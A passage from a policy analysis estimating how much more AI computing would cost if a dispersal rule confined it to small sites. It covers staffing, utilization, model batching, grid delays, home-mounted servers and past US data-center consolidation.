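The cost of slower repairs depends on how often servers fail and how long they stay out of use. If each server needs one hands-on repair a year and is out of use for *t* hours, the owner loses *t* / 8,760 of that server's work for the year.

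| Arrangement | Hours out of use per repair | Work lost |
|---|---|---|
| Technician always on site | 4 | 0.05% |
| Crew that finishes repairs within a day | 24 | 0.3% |
| One visit a week | 88 on average | 1.0% |

A 1-megawatt site that relied on weekly visits would lose about 1% more of its work than a staffed site, but would save most of the 6.9% that a technician post costs. On these assumptions, a post pays for itself at about 7 megawatts if the alternative is a weekly visit, and at about 30 megawatts if the alternative is a crew that finishes repairs within a day. The loss could be larger for jobs that use many servers at once, since one server's failure can stop the whole job. Spare servers would reduce the delay, but the owner would have to buy them.

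A power or cooling failure can stop the entire site. Each hour of outage costs a 1-megawatt site about $970 in idle equipment, so a technician post would have to prevent 600 hours (25 days) of outages a year to pay for itself. However, an outage can cost users far more than the idle equipment, for example if a hospital or bank depends on the service.

Van Loo warns that one fault often leads to others, and that an emergency can get much worse before an operator arrives. In the Uptime Institute's incident records, spare equipment accounted for 38% of avoided incidents, while proper maintenance and technicians who noticed problems early accounted for 42%. A remote site could still have scheduled maintenance, but it would lose some of the early warnings.

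### Crews that serve several sites

Several sites can share a roving crew. One technician post shared by ten 1-megawatt sites costs each of them $58,400 a year, or 0.7% of the baseline. If the 1,000 servers across these sites each need one repair a year, and each repair takes three hours including the drive, the crew spends 3,000 of its 8,760 hours on repairs. That leaves time for inspections and routine maintenance. Thirty sites would need 9,000 hours of repairs, which exceeds the hours in one post.

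A minimum distance between sites would limit this saving, since doubling the distance cuts the number of sites within a given radius to about a quarter. If only two 1-megawatt sites were close enough to share a crew, each would pay 3.4%. An owner with scattered sites could instead hire a local maintenance company that also serves other customers. IEEE Spectrum reports that data centers are outsourcing more of their critical maintenance to specialists.

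### Space in a staffed building

A small installation can also use the staff of the building that houses it. If a university put 16 H100s in an existing server room, a technician might spend two hours a week on them. That would cost about $6,900 a year, or 4% of the baseline cost of a 20-kilowatt site. The university wouldn't need to hire anyone, but repairs might have to wait until the next working day.

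The same approach could work for a megawatt of AI chips in an ordinary data center, if the dispersal rule counted only AI computing. The owner of the chips would pay for one-thirtieth of the staff at a 30-megawatt site, or about $133,000 a year at KPMG's American average. This is 1.6% of the baseline, and it includes fast repairs. The landlord might also charge a fee each time its technicians worked on the servers. The number of suitable buildings would limit how many chips owners could place this way, especially if each building could hold only one small AI installation.

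### The staffing penalty at each site size

The table adds up labor, security, maintenance and the work lost to slower repairs, then subtracts $48,000 per megawatt, the cost of staffing a gigawatt site at Kansas City's ratio. The staffed column assumes a guard and one technician at 1 and 5 megawatts, and a guard and two technicians at larger sites. The other column assumes one roving technician post for every 10 megawatts, $30,000 a year per site for cameras and alarms, and repairs within a day. In both columns, maintenance costs twice the KPMG figure at 1 megawatt and 1.5 times the figure at 5 megawatts. The 20-kilowatt site uses a host building's technician.

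| Site size | With staff on site at all hours | With shared staff |
|---|---|---|
| 100 megawatts | 0% | not needed |
| 20 megawatts | 0.3% | not needed |
| 5 megawatts | 2.0% | 0.8% |
| 1 megawatt | 11.1% | 1.5% |
| 20 kilowatts | impractical | about 4% |

A permitted user with 1-megawatt sites therefore has a strong reason to share staff, unless outages are very expensive or the sites are too far apart. The 20-megawatt figure assumes a small crew. With 1.6 workers per megawatt, as in the average Virginia building, the penalty would be 1.7%.

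## Useful work per chip in a small site

If two sites cost the same per megawatt but the chips in one do less useful work, each unit of work costs more there. Small sites can lose work because they need more spare capacity for busy moments, and because a large model may run best on more chips than the site holds. These losses are in addition to the hours that chips spend waiting for repairs.

### Spare capacity for busy moments

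Requests to an AI model arrive unevenly, so a site with only enough capacity for its average load would be overloaded about half the time. Suppose that jobs arrive independently, and that each one occupies a serving unit, such as a server, while it runs. If *n* jobs run at once on average, the number at any moment follows a Poisson distribution, which has a standard deviation of √*n*. An owner who wants a safety margin of *z* standard deviations needs *n* + *z*√*n* units, and the average share of them in use is

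utilization = *n* / (*n* + *z*√*n*).

This is the formula that Church and colleagues used for spare capacity, with the load counted in whole jobs and the safety margin written as *z*. With *z* = 2, demand exceeds capacity about 2% of the time. An average load of 16 jobs then needs capacity for 24, so utilization is 67%. An average load of 1,000 jobs needs capacity for 1,063, so utilization is 94%.

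A simulation by Harms and Yamartino gave a similar result. They modeled data centers of various sizes serving many random workloads that resembled web traffic, and added workloads until server availability fell below 99.9% or 99.99%. A pool of 1,000 servers could run at about 90% utilization. The formula gives 91% and 89% for those two targets, which correspond to *z* of about 3.1 and 3.7. The simulation assumed that demand varied only randomly and that work could move between servers instantly, so real pools would have lower utilization.

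The table applies the formula with *z* = 2 to sites that can't share work, assuming 10 kilowatts per eight-chip server. In one case, each job fills a whole server. In the other, 30 independent users share each server, so their random peaks partly cancel out. The extra cost is relative to a gigawatt site running the same kind of work.

| Site size | Servers | Utilization, one job per server | Extra cost per unit of work | Utilization, 30 users per server | Extra cost per unit of work |
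|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 megawatts | 10,000 | 98% | 1.4% | 99.6% | 0.2% |
| 20 megawatts | 2,000 | 96% | 3.9% | 99% | 0.7% |
| 5 megawatts | 500 | 91% | 8.7% | 98% | 1.5% |
| 1 megawatt | 100 | 82% | 21% | 96% | 3.6% |
| 20 kilowatts | 2 | 27% | 271% | 77% | 29% |

A public chatbot is closer to the case with many users per server, while a company whose customers start large jobs without warning is closer to the other case. The formula is unreliable for a load of only one or two units, so the 271% is only a sign that two isolated servers can't reliably respond quickly and also stay busy.

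### Daily peaks and uncertain growth

Demand has daily and seasonal peaks as well as random variation. Harms and Yamartino found that an organization's peak use can be twice its daily average, and that seasonal peaks range from 1.5 to 10 times the average, depending on the industry. A large site serving the same customers has the same peaks, so these don't necessarily add to the dispersal penalty.

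Small sites need more total capacity if each one serves a narrower group of customers. Suppose office workers and home users each need twice their average capacity at their busiest hour, but the two groups together need only 1.3 times their combined average because they are busy at different hours. Separate sites for the two groups would then need 54% more capacity than one shared site. An owner could avoid this by assigning a mixture of customers to each site, which doesn't require moving any work between sites.

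Growth is also hard to predict. Harms and Yamartino estimated that organizations with up to 1,000 servers buy 30–40% more than they would need as customers of a public cloud, because they have to order equipment before they know their demand. An owner of many small sites can forecast its total demand and send new customers wherever there is room, which a company limited to one small site can't do.

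Some work can wait until users are less active. Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism* reports that on one day in February 2025, the service run by DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, used 278 eight-chip servers at its peak and 227 on average, or 82% of the peak. At night, DeepSeek moved idle servers to research and training. A permitted user could fill quiet hours at a site of any size with lawful work that isn't urgent, such as processing documents in bulk. DeepSeek's peak of 2,224 chips would need about 2.8 megawatts at 1.25 kilowatts each, so its whole service could have fitted in one 5-megawatt site.

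### Sending requests between sites

An owner can recover most of the loss from random peaks by sending requests to whichever site has room. If a thousand 1-megawatt sites share all their work, they need about as much spare capacity as a single gigawatt site. Sharing among just ten sites would reduce the 21% penalty in the table to about 6%.

Only a small share of the work has to move. If each site had just enough servers for its average load of *n* servers, the expected overflow would be about 0.4√*n* servers' worth of work. For an average load of 100 servers, that is four servers' worth, or 4% of the load.

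Distance causes little delay. Signals in optical fiber take about 5 microseconds per kilometer, so a round trip to a site 1,000 kilometers away adds about 10 milliseconds. A model that writes 100 tokens (words or parts of words) a second takes the same time to produce one token, so the answer would start about 10 milliseconds late and then arrive at the normal speed.

The data link can also be modest. In *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025), the open-source group LMSYS reported that each eight-chip server read 52,300 tokens a second and wrote 22,300. At about four bytes per token, a 1-megawatt site with 100 such servers would handle 240 megabits a second, which an ordinary business line can carry. Training needs a much faster link. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* estimates that a 10-gigabit line with a typical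 internet delay could exchange training results within a second only for models of up to 560 million parameters (the numbers a model learns), which is tiny by current standards. A dispersal rule could therefore limit data links tightly enough to obstruct large training runs while still letting sites share requests.

Long conversations are harder to move. A site keeps intermediate results from earlier turns in its chips' memory so that it doesn't have to process the whole conversation again. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* describes a benchmark based on recorded sessions with AI coding tools. The median request contains 140,000 tokens, and a site could ideally reuse stored results for 99.2% of them. A site that took over such a session would have to either fetch the stored results or process all 140,000 tokens instead of about 1,100. Mazurek and Schreiber (2025) calculate in *DeepSeek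 Inference Theoretical Model* that DeepSeek's V3 model stores 70 kilobytes per token, so the site would have to fetch nearly 10 gigabytes, which takes eight seconds on a 10-gigabit line. Owners would therefore mostly redirect new sessions and leave running ones where they are.

With this kind of sharing, the penalty for uneven demand is probably below 1% at sites of 1 megawatt or more. If the rule forbids shared operation, the penalties are those in the table, minus whatever the owner can recover by running non-urgent work on idle chips.

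### Why large models run on groups of chips

Sharing requests doesn't help if a site has too few chips to run a model efficiently. To write each token, chips read the model's parameters from memory. Reading them takes about as long for one user as for many, so owners process many users' requests in a batch.

Most leading models now use a design called mixture of experts, which makes large batches more important. These models contain many small networks, called experts, and use only a few of them for each token. *Mixture-of-Experts Serving* (2026) notes that DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion per token. Different users' tokens need different experts, so the tokens in a small batch share few of them.

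Mazurek and Schreiber give a formula for this. DeepSeek-V3 has 256 experts in most of its layers and picks eight for each token. If it picked them at random, a batch of *N* users would need an average of

256 × (1 − (31/32)^*N*)

experts per layer. One user needs eight. Sixteen users need about 102, or more than six each, so they share very little. A batch of 128 users needs about 252, or two each, and 1,024 users need all 256, or one for every four users.

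Larger groups of chips can also share one copy of the model. Patel, Quilici and Shan (2026) explain in *InferenceX v2* that 32 chips can hold a single copy of DeepSeek's R1 model, with each chip reading only its own share of about 21 billion parameters. If the same chips worked in four separate groups of eight, they would hold and read four copies. The extra copies would take up memory that could hold more users' conversations.

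The disadvantage of a larger group is that its chips must exchange data for every token. DeepSeek R1 needs about 120 exchanges per token. Within one Nvidia server or rack, each chip can send 900 gigabytes a second, but links between servers commonly carry only 50. The number of chips on the fast links therefore matters a lot. Nvidia sells its recent chips in servers of eight and in racks of 72.

### Output per chip in servers and racks

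SemiAnalysis regularly measures how many tokens each chip processes at a given speed per user. The DeepSeek R1 results in the table come from its *GB200 NVL72 vs B200 on DeepSeek R1 670B*, which describes tests from May 2026. SemiAnalysis also compared the same hardware on the Kimi K2 models from the Chinese company Moonshot. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, a newer and larger model, SemiAnalysis replayed coding sessions on a later generation of chips.

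| Model | Tokens per second for each user | Tokens per second per chip, eight-chip servers | Tokens per second per chip, 72-chip rack | Rack's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 25 | 12,292 | 14,125 | 1.15 times |
| DeepSeek R1 | 75 | 6,968 | 9,379 | 1.35 times |
| DeepSeek R1 | 125 | 941 | 4,130 | 4.4 times |
| DeepSeek R1 | 200 | 332 | 432 | 1.3 times |
| DeepSeek R1 | 250 | 193 | 186 | none |
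| Kimi K2 | 64 | 3,754 | 8,980 | 2.4 times |
| Kimi K2 | 103 | 1,594 | 1,545 | none |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 90 | 21,708 | 88,840 | 4.1 times |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 155 | 6,876 | 20,218 | 2.9 times |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 220 | 3,781 | 5,755 | 1.5 times |

The rack's advantage is greatest at medium response speeds, where the slower links between servers limit how much work the servers can do. When users accept slow answers, servers can gather large batches and do other work while data travels between servers. At very high speeds, batches are so small that even the slower links have spare capacity.

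Many users don't need those mid-range speeds. Patel and colleagues found that a typical commercial provider served DeepSeek R1 at about 35 tokens a second per user. At that speed, the rack does about 15% more work per chip, but each chip costs 13% more per hour, so the cost per token is almost the same. SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek V4 Pro on B300* shows a similar pattern for that model. At 30 tokens a second per user, eight-chip servers processed about 88,000 tokens a second per chip, about the same as the rack processed at 90 tokens a second per user. The servers' throughput fell to about 11,000 tokens a second per chip at 75 tokens a second per user.

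The size of the gap also depends on software. In February 2026, Patel and colleagues reported that a rack produced nearly three times as much per chip as eight-chip servers at 60 tokens a second per user. In the May tests, a rack produced only 1.2 times as much per chip at that speed, perhaps because the software for the servers had improved.

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of group size, because the racks also have faster links between chips. NVIDIA ran a cleaner test with DeepSeek R1 and found that, at 100 tokens a second per user, groups of 32 chips produced up to 1.8 times as much output per chip as groups of eight. That figure is an upper limit for the test, and NVIDIA has a reason to choose a favorable case because it makes the racks.

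### The smallest site that can run a large model efficiently

A dispersal rule would sacrifice the rack's advantage only if it made sites too small to hold a rack. SemiAnalysis's figures for output per megawatt imply that recent chips need about 2 kilowatts each, including their share of the other equipment. An eight-chip server therefore needs about 15 kilowatts and a rack about 150. A 1-megawatt site can hold six racks, while a 20-kilowatt site can hold only one of these servers.

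An efficient group of chips can be smaller than a rack. In SemiAnalysis' *GB200 NVL72 vs B200 on Kimi K2.5*, the best results came from racks in which only 8 or 16 chips worked together to write the answers. In SemiAnalysis' *GB300 NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72 Inference Performance & Perf per Dollar*, the best results for DeepSeek V4 Pro used 24 to 32 chips, including those that read the users' requests. At 2 kilowatts each, those chips would need 50–65 kilowatts.

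Older chips need larger groups. Mazurek and Schreiber tested DeepSeek-V3 on 32 H100s, and total output stopped rising at about 1,000 simultaneous users, when the chips ran out of memory for conversations. LMSYS used 96 H100s, which need about 120 kilowatts, and nearly matched the output per server of DeepSeek's own system. *Mixture-of-Experts Serving* describes DeepSeek's published design, which uses 320 chips just to generate the answers. Those chips need about 400 kilowatts, at 1.25 kilowatts each.

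Output per chip therefore starts to fall when a site is smaller than a threshold between 50 and 400 kilowatts, depending on the chips and the model. Above that size, extra chips mostly run more copies of the model, which could run just as well in another town. A cap of 1 megawatt would barely reduce output per chip. The threshold could rise if future models need much larger groups of chips.

NVIDIA's test and the slow-speed results for DeepSeek R1 suggest that each unit of work costs roughly 15–80% more at a 20-kilowatt site for the largest models. A model with 120 billion parameters, stored at four bits each, takes up about 60 gigabytes and fits on one H100. DeepSeek V4 Pro's parameters take up about 800 gigabytes, more than 60% of the combined memory of 16 H100s, which leaves little memory for serving users.

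The number of users can matter more than the number of chips. In the rack tests of DeepSeek V4 Pro, output rose from 139 tokens a second per chip with 18 users to more than 10,000 with 4,096 users. A 1-megawatt site with about 470 chips would need some 80,000 simultaneous users for all its chips to reach that output. A company with many sites could dedicate each one to a single model, so that all of a site's users shared the same batches. If a university had 16 chips and a dozen users, the chips would be mostly idle, and moving them to a large data center would help only if the university shared them with other organizations.

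Promising users a minimum speed makes it harder for small owners to get useful work from each chip. Mazurek and Schreiber calculated the largest batch that still gives every user at least 20 tokens a second, and found that this limit hurts small groups of chips most. However, small sites have no disadvantage when speed matters more than cost. SemiAnalysis reported that one eight-chip server with specialized software reached 340 tokens a second for a single user, while the previous record for the same model was 181, set on a rack. The server could handle only one request at a time, so its users would pay a high price per token.

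### Jobs that need more than one site

Some permitted users will want to train models or run scientific computations that need more chips than one site holds. Epoch AI has made the best estimate of the effects of splitting such a job. It modeled a 10-gigawatt training run across 23 sites in the eastern United States, joined by 4,800 kilometers of fiber. At each step, the sites process separate shares of the training data and then combine their results. Epoch AI found that the run would take at most 5% longer than on a single campus and that the network would add less than 1% to construction costs.

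The network would cost $410 million, or $41,000 per megawatt. With a capital recovery factor of 0.13, that is about $5,300 per megawatt each year, less than 0.1% of the baseline. Nearly all of the extra cost would come from the lost time, which could raise the cost of each unit of work by up to about 5%. Epoch AI didn't estimate the cost of the other disadvantages, which include more points of failure, more complicated software and the need for construction permits in several states.

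The sites in that study average more than 400 megawatts, far above any cap in this comparison. Fiber would cost more per megawatt for small sites, because laying a kilometer costs about $60,000 regardless of the site's size. If a 1-megawatt site needed 20 kilometers of new fiber, it would cost about $156,000 a year, or 1.8% of the baseline. For a 400-megawatt site, the same line would cost less than 0.01%. Equipment at each stop also delays the data slightly. Epoch AI found this delay negligible for dozens of sites but expected it to matter for thousands.

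A dispersal rule's limits on data links would probably prevent such an arrangement. Few permitted training runs would need it if the cap were 1 megawatt or more, because a 1-megawatt site would take about two weeks to finish the largest run that MIRI's draft agreement allows. Under a lower cap, running a job for longer on fewer chips costs about the same per unit of computing, but the user has to wait longer for the result.

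Scientific work varies more in how easily it can be split among sites. A laboratory that screens thousands of possible drug molecules can divide them among sites with almost no loss of efficiency, because each calculation is independent. A detailed weather simulation is much harder to split, because neighboring regions of the atmosphere affect each other at every step.

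## Where small sites cost less than large ones

Small sites can avoid some of the costs and delays of large ones. The owner of a gigawatt campus usually has to pay for a substation, protect the whole site against power failures, and wait a long time for a grid connection. Church and colleagues argued in 2008 that such costs can outweigh the savings from size. Several companies are now trying versions of their idea with AI chips.

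### The condominium calculation

Church and colleagues compared two ways to house 54,000 servers that draw 13.5 megawatts. A data center would cost over $200 million, not including the servers. The alternative was to put 48 servers in each of 1,125 condominiums, which would cost $100,000 each, or $112.5 million in total. Electricity would cost 3 cents per kilowatt-hour at the data center and 9 cents at the condominiums. The owner would also rent the condominiums to tenants, who would live with 12 kilowatts of servers giving off as much heat as eight electric heaters. The rent would bring in $8.1 million a year after vacancies and condominium fees, more than the extra cost of electricity.

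They offered this as a thought experiment, and the rent is its least realistic part. The table leaves out the rent and adds backup power, which the condominiums lacked. Church and colleagues put backup at 20% or more of a large data center's infrastructure cost, so the last column adds $40 million, or about $36,000 per condominium. The yearly charge for the buildings uses the factor of 0.13.

| Yearly cost | Data center | Condominiums with rent | Without rent | Without rent, with backup power |
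|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buildings and backup | $26.0 million | $14.6 million | $14.6 million | $19.8 million |
| Electricity | $3.5 million | $10.6 million | $10.6 million | $10.6 million |
| Condominium fees | none | $2.7 million | $2.7 million | $2.7 million |
| Rent received | none | −$10.8 million | none | none |
| Total | $29.5 million | $17.1 million | $27.9 million | $33.1 million |

With rent, the condominiums are 42% cheaper than the large data center. Without rent they are 5% cheaper, and with backup power they cost 12% more. The last result depends on the data center's very low electricity price, which Church and colleagues admitted was getting hard to negotiate. If the data center paid 6 cents per kilowatt-hour, the condominiums would cost the same as the data center.

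Current prices are less favorable to the condominiums. A $300,000 condominium holding 12 kilowatts of servers would cost $25 million per megawatt, about twice the price of an ordinary data center. American households paid about 16.5 cents per kilowatt-hour for electricity in 2024, according to the US Energy Information Administration, about 8 cents more than the price in Epoch AI's model.

Server racks once drew 10–20 kilowatts, but racks for AI work now draw more than 100, according to TechTarget's *Distributed computing*. One 72-chip rack needs about 150 kilowatts, as much as 12 condominiums could supply together. A condominium could still power a single eight-chip server, but the largest models run more efficiently on bigger groups of chips.

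### AI servers on the walls of houses

Span, a California company, avoids the cost of buying homes by putting servers on other people's houses. Its XFRA unit holds 16 Nvidia chips and comes with a home battery, according to pv magazine's *Span and Nvidia to develop AI data centers in your backyard* (2026). A house with a 200-amp connection has up to 19.2 kilowatts to spare. If a house loses power, the network moves its computing to other houses. Residents get cheap or free electricity and internet access in return for hosting the unit.

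Span says it can install 8,000 units six times faster than a 100-megawatt data center of the same capacity can be built, and at a fifth of the cost, according to The MortgagePoint's *Nvidia, PulteGroup Helping a Startup Put Mini Data Centers on Homes* (2026). The cost claim is plausible only if it leaves out the chips, which cost about the same anywhere. A fifth of the usual $12 million per megawatt would be $2.4 million, or $30,000 per house. That would save the owner about $1.25 million per megawatt each year, or 14.7% of the baseline.

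Other costs would offset much of that saving. Span expects to pay ordinary residential electricity rates, which at the national average would add 6.8%. Giving each household $2,500 a year in free power and internet access would add another 2.4%. That would leave a saving of 5–6%, before any repairs. For the largest models, the 15–80% higher cost per unit of work at a 20-kilowatt site would far exceed this saving.

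Span's figures also come from plans rather than experience. The MortgagePoint reported in May 2026 that the homebuilder PulteGroup had installed units in a handful of communities, but *Nvidia and PulteGroup are helping this startup put mini data centers* (Olick) reported an installation at only one house. Span planned a 100-home trial for the third quarter. In September it expanded a partnership with the solar company Sunrun to put units in new housing developments (Corbit, 2026, *Sunrun and SPAN Bring AI Compute Infrastructure to New Home Communities*).

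### Reusing existing buildings

A small group of servers may fit into a building that already has power, cooling and a data connection. Church and colleagues compared data centers to conferences, since many universities can hold a small workshop in a spare room, but any city would have to build something to host the Olympics.

Schneider Electric, which sells equipment for small data centers, estimates in a white paper that reusing a building cuts capital cost by 42% compared with a traditional build, according to the summary on DatacenterDynamics. If the traditional build is a large site costing $12 million per megawatt, the saving is about $655,000 a year, or 7.7% of the baseline. If it is a new 1-megawatt site, which costs 36% more per megawatt than a large one, the reused building is only 21% cheaper than the large site, and the saving falls to 3.9% of the baseline.

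Reusing a building's structure and interior can't save 42% by itself, because they make up only 9% of construction cost in Turner & Townsend's breakdown. To save that much, an owner also has to reuse electrical and cooling equipment with enough spare capacity for the chips. An office's air conditioning might handle one or two eight-chip servers, but a 150-kilowatt rack would need a new liquid cooling system and probably a new power supply, so the owner would still have to buy most of the expensive parts.

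Telephone companies may have the most suitable buildings, because their exchanges and regional hubs already have strong power supplies and fiber. RCR Wireless' *Nvidia and global telcos are building "AI grids"* (2026) describes plans by six operators, including AT&T and Comcast, to run AI models in these buildings. Comcast found in tests that this could be cheaper and faster than using a central data center during bursts of demand. RCR Wireless also notes that earlier plans to move computing closer to users were often oversold.

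### Other sites in place of generators

When work can move between sites, an owner may not need generators at every one. If a small site loses power, the others can serve its users. If backup power makes up 20% of a construction cost of $12 million per megawatt, leaving it out saves $2.4 million per megawatt, or 3.7% of the baseline each year. It would also avoid the high cost of N+1 redundancy at small sites.

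However, the other sites need spare capacity for the extra users, and idle chips cost more than generators. The method breaks even at about 27 sites for each spare one, so it suits an owner with many small sites better than an owner with a few large ones.

Owners whose computing jobs can wait out an outage don't need generators or a spare site. If the grid fails for eight hours a year, a 1-megawatt site loses about $7,800 worth of equipment time, while backup power would cost about $312,000 a year. A large site running only such jobs could also go without generators, so that saving comes from the type of work rather than the size of the site.

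Failover works only if the sites fail at different times. A storm or regional blackout could stop many of them at once, especially if their owner placed them close together to share repair crews. A ban on shared operation would rule out failover.

Church and colleagues also expected small sites to save on networking. A site with a few thousand servers could use ordinary switches costing around $10,000, while a very large one also needed routers costing closer to $1 million. For AI, this saving depends little on using small sites, because someone who only runs trained models could fill a large building with many separate groups of chips and leave out most of the network between them.

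### Spare capacity on the grid

Utilities build their networks for the busiest hours of the year, so many lines and power plants have spare capacity the rest of the time. Church and colleagues argued that small sites can use capacity that is too scattered for a large one. A utility that supplies 20 megawatts to a data center may be unable or unwilling to supply another 20 in the same place, but it might have 1 megawatt free in each of 20 other places.

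The first large test of this idea with AI chips is just beginning. In February 2026, EPRI (2026) announced a project with Nvidia, the warehouse owner Prologis and the data center builder InfraPartners. They plan data centers of 5–20 megawatts at or near substations with spare capacity, and want at least five in development by the end of 2026. The full pilot is to have about 25 sites across five US utilities, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Your Next AI Query May Travel Where the Power Is* (2026). When a substation is overloaded, the data center there will pass work to another site. Nvidia and EPRI expect this to happen about 0.1% of the time, or nine hours a year, according to AI Nexus Daily, which reprinted the article. *Distributed inference turns stranded power into AI compute* (Anthony, 2026) describes a similar plan by Dell to use spare power at scattered sites.

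Much of the spare capacity would also suit larger sites. Epoch AI found 23 gas power plants in the eastern United States that each had 300–800 megawatts to spare. It also cites an estimate that the US grid could supply 76 gigawatts of new data centers if they cut their power use for about 22 hours a year. An owner would lose about 0.25% of a year's work to these cuts, which large sites can make too. NVIDIA and Emerald AI (2026), who sell technology for this purpose, say that flexible data centers could free up as much as 100 gigawatts.

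The particular advantage of a small site is therefore that it can use spare capacity in local wires and transformers. A substation with 10 megawatts to spare is useless to a gigawatt campus, however much the power plants can produce. For a site in a single house, even this advantage may be smaller than it looks, because utilities size a street's transformer assuming that its houses rarely reach their peak together. One house can safely use its spare 19.2 kilowatts, but a whole street doing so could overload the transformer.

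Using spare capacity saves little on the connection, which costs a 1-megawatt site about 0.5% of the baseline per year. The main benefit is that the site might open sooner.

### What a year of delay costs

In *The Compute Coalition*, written for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) modeled the value of a 100-megawatt AI data center. They counted 12 years of revenue and costs, plus an estimate of what the site would be worth afterwards. In the United States, the value was about $10 billion. A one-year delay reduced that value by $543 million, more than the $441 million lost by doubling the price of electricity. They expect similar results for a gigawatt site because most costs grow in proportion to the amount of computing equipment.

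Most of the loss comes from discounting, because the owner receives the same profits a year later. At the model's 6% cost of capital, $10 billion a year from now is worth $566 million less than $10 billion today, which is close to the model's result.

These losses can be compared with the dispersal penalty by spreading them over 12 years. At 6%, the capital recovery factor is 0.12.

| Delay | Loss for a 100-megawatt site | Yearly loss per megawatt | Share of baseline |
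|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | $178 million | $0.21 million | 2.5% |
| 6 months | $353 million | $0.42 million | 5.0% |
| 1 year | $543 million | $0.65 million | 7.6% |
| 18 months | $877 million | $1.05 million | 12.3% |

The percentages are somewhat too high because the model also counts value after the twelfth year. The six-month loss is more than half of the one-year loss because the model discounts in whole years. Even so, if savings from size stop at 45 megawatts, opening a year earlier would be worth more than the 6.5% that a 1-megawatt site adds in construction costs.

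### How long small and large sites wait

Whether small sites open sooner is much less certain than the value of doing so. Published waiting times are usually given by country or region, not by size of site. Phillips-Robins and colleagues, for example, list waits for a grid connection of one to three years for the United States as a whole and up to seven years in Northern Virginia. The table gives the few times that apply to a particular size or type of site. They are measured between different start and end points, so they are only roughly comparable. The last two come from Electric Era (2026), which sells batteries to data centers.

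| Project | Time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Grid connection request of 200 megawatts or more | Over 55 months | Epoch AI |
| 100-megawatt site on the grid | 30 months to first operation | Phillips-Robins and colleagues |
| 100-megawatt site with its own gas power | 18 months to first operation | Phillips-Robins and colleagues |
| Utility upgrade for a site that has reached its limit | 5–7 years or more | Electric Era |
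| Batteries for such a site | 12–18 months | Electric Era |

The wait for very large connections is long, but it is just as long for a small site if the local network is full. Electric Era's customers include small data centers that turn away business because they can't get more power. Small sites have an advantage only where a substation has room, and EPRI says only that these sites can be set up quickly. Span claims to be six times faster. If that is true relative to the 18–30 months for a 100-megawatt site, Span would need three to five months.

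Large builders can also pay to avoid the wait. OpenAI's campus in Abilene, Texas, which used gas turbines, had its first 147 megawatts running in 13 months, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. Anthropic is reportedly spending $3.4 billion on gas generators with a capacity of 1.7 gigawatts, or $2 million per megawatt, according to *There's a catch with smaller AI data centers* (Lorica, 2026). With the extra capacity needed for cooling, generators at that price would add about 3.5% to the baseline each year, not counting the higher cost of power generated on site. A builder would gladly pay that to avoid a year's delay, which would cost 7.6%.

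On-site power therefore limits the value of opening a small site sooner. If a large site with gas generators opens in 18 months and a small one at a substation opens in 12, the small site gains six months, not the several years that the grid figures suggest. Six months is still worth about 5%, which exceeds the 1.2% construction premium at 20 megawatts if construction savings from size stop at 45 megawatts. The gain could grow if generators run short. Large turbines take two to three years or more to arrive, and GE Vernova, a leading manufacturer, is sold out through 2028. On-site generation can also face lawsuits, such as the one neighbors brought against xAI over its turbines.

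### If every user built small sites at once

Owners of the first few small sites can choose the substations with the most spare capacity, but under a dispersal rule, thousands of owners would want those same substations. Even if all 25 pilot sites reached 20 megawatts each, together they would replace only half of a one-gigawatt campus.

There might be enough power plants, because moving chips doesn't change the total demand for electricity. But local equipment and people to approve the connections would be in short supply. A utility that used to study one request for a gigawatt would have to study 1,000 requests for a megawatt each. Phillips-Robins and colleagues describe how wind and solar farms, which are smaller and more numerous than older power plants, overwhelmed the US system for connecting new generators. In 2023 a new power source took an average of five years to connect, compared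 with less than two years between 2000 and 2007.

Better use of the grid could ease the problem, though it would benefit large sites as well as small ones. The Brattle Group's *New Brattle Report Finds Better Utilization of Existing Power Grid* (2026) suggests that better use could bring large connections forward by several years. A coalition that includes Span and Google helped pay for the study.

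Small sites have no speed advantage for chips that are already running, because their campus has power and its owner would have to wait for new sites before moving anything. If chips with five years of use left stood idle for six months, the owner would have to recover their remaining cost from four and a half years of work. The chips' cost per unit of work would rise by 11%, and the total cost by about 7.6%. Governments could avoid most of this loss by letting owners finish the new sites before closing the old ones.

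### If an agreement reduced demand

The value of speed also depends on how profitable computing is. Phillips-Robins and colleagues assume that a 100-megawatt site earns nearly $200 million a month once fully running. That is about $24 million per megawatt a year, almost three times the baseline cost. But they expect the price of time on each chip to fall as newer chips appear.

An agreement that banned the largest training runs would free many chips for other work, and the price of computing could fall sharply. In the model, a 5% rise in revenue increases the site's value by 8.5%. If the same ratio holds for a fall, a 30% drop in revenue would cut the value roughly in half, and a year's delay would cost about $270 million instead of $543 million. A 59% drop would make the site worthless, so its owner would lose no money by opening late. Large sites would also wait less, because fewer companies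 would be applying for grid connections by then.

Prices could instead stay high if the agreement restricted the supply of new chips while businesses kept finding uses for existing models. Opening early would still be valuable, but a small site with power might stand empty while its owner waited for chips.

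## What past consolidations and size limits show

Past government efforts to change the size of data centers offer a partial check on these estimates. US agencies have closed thousands of small data centers since 2010, China has discouraged small ones, and the Netherlands has restricted very large ones since 2022. None of the three governments appears to have measured the cost per unit of computing before and after the change, so the cases provide more evidence about behavior than about prices.

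### The US program to close government data centers

In 2010 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies' spending, began a program to merge and close government data centers. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, followed the results. By August 2018 the 24 participating agencies had closed 6,250 of the 12,166 data centers they had reported, according to GAO's *Data Center Optimization*.

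Most of the closed sites were tiny. From 2016, OMB counted any room with at least one working server as a data center. It called a site "tiered" if it had its own space, cooling, battery-backed power supply and generator, and "non-tiered" otherwise. Non-tiered rooms, many of them closets, made up 5,703 of the closures, or 91%.

The number of open sites is a poor measure of progress because OMB kept changing the definition. Agencies reported 2,094 data centers in July 2010, when only rooms above 500 square feet counted. After OMB included smaller rooms, 5,916 were still open in August 2018, despite the closures. In 2019 OMB stopped counting closets, and agencies dropped about 4,500 facilities from their lists, according to GAO's *Data Center Optimization* (2021).

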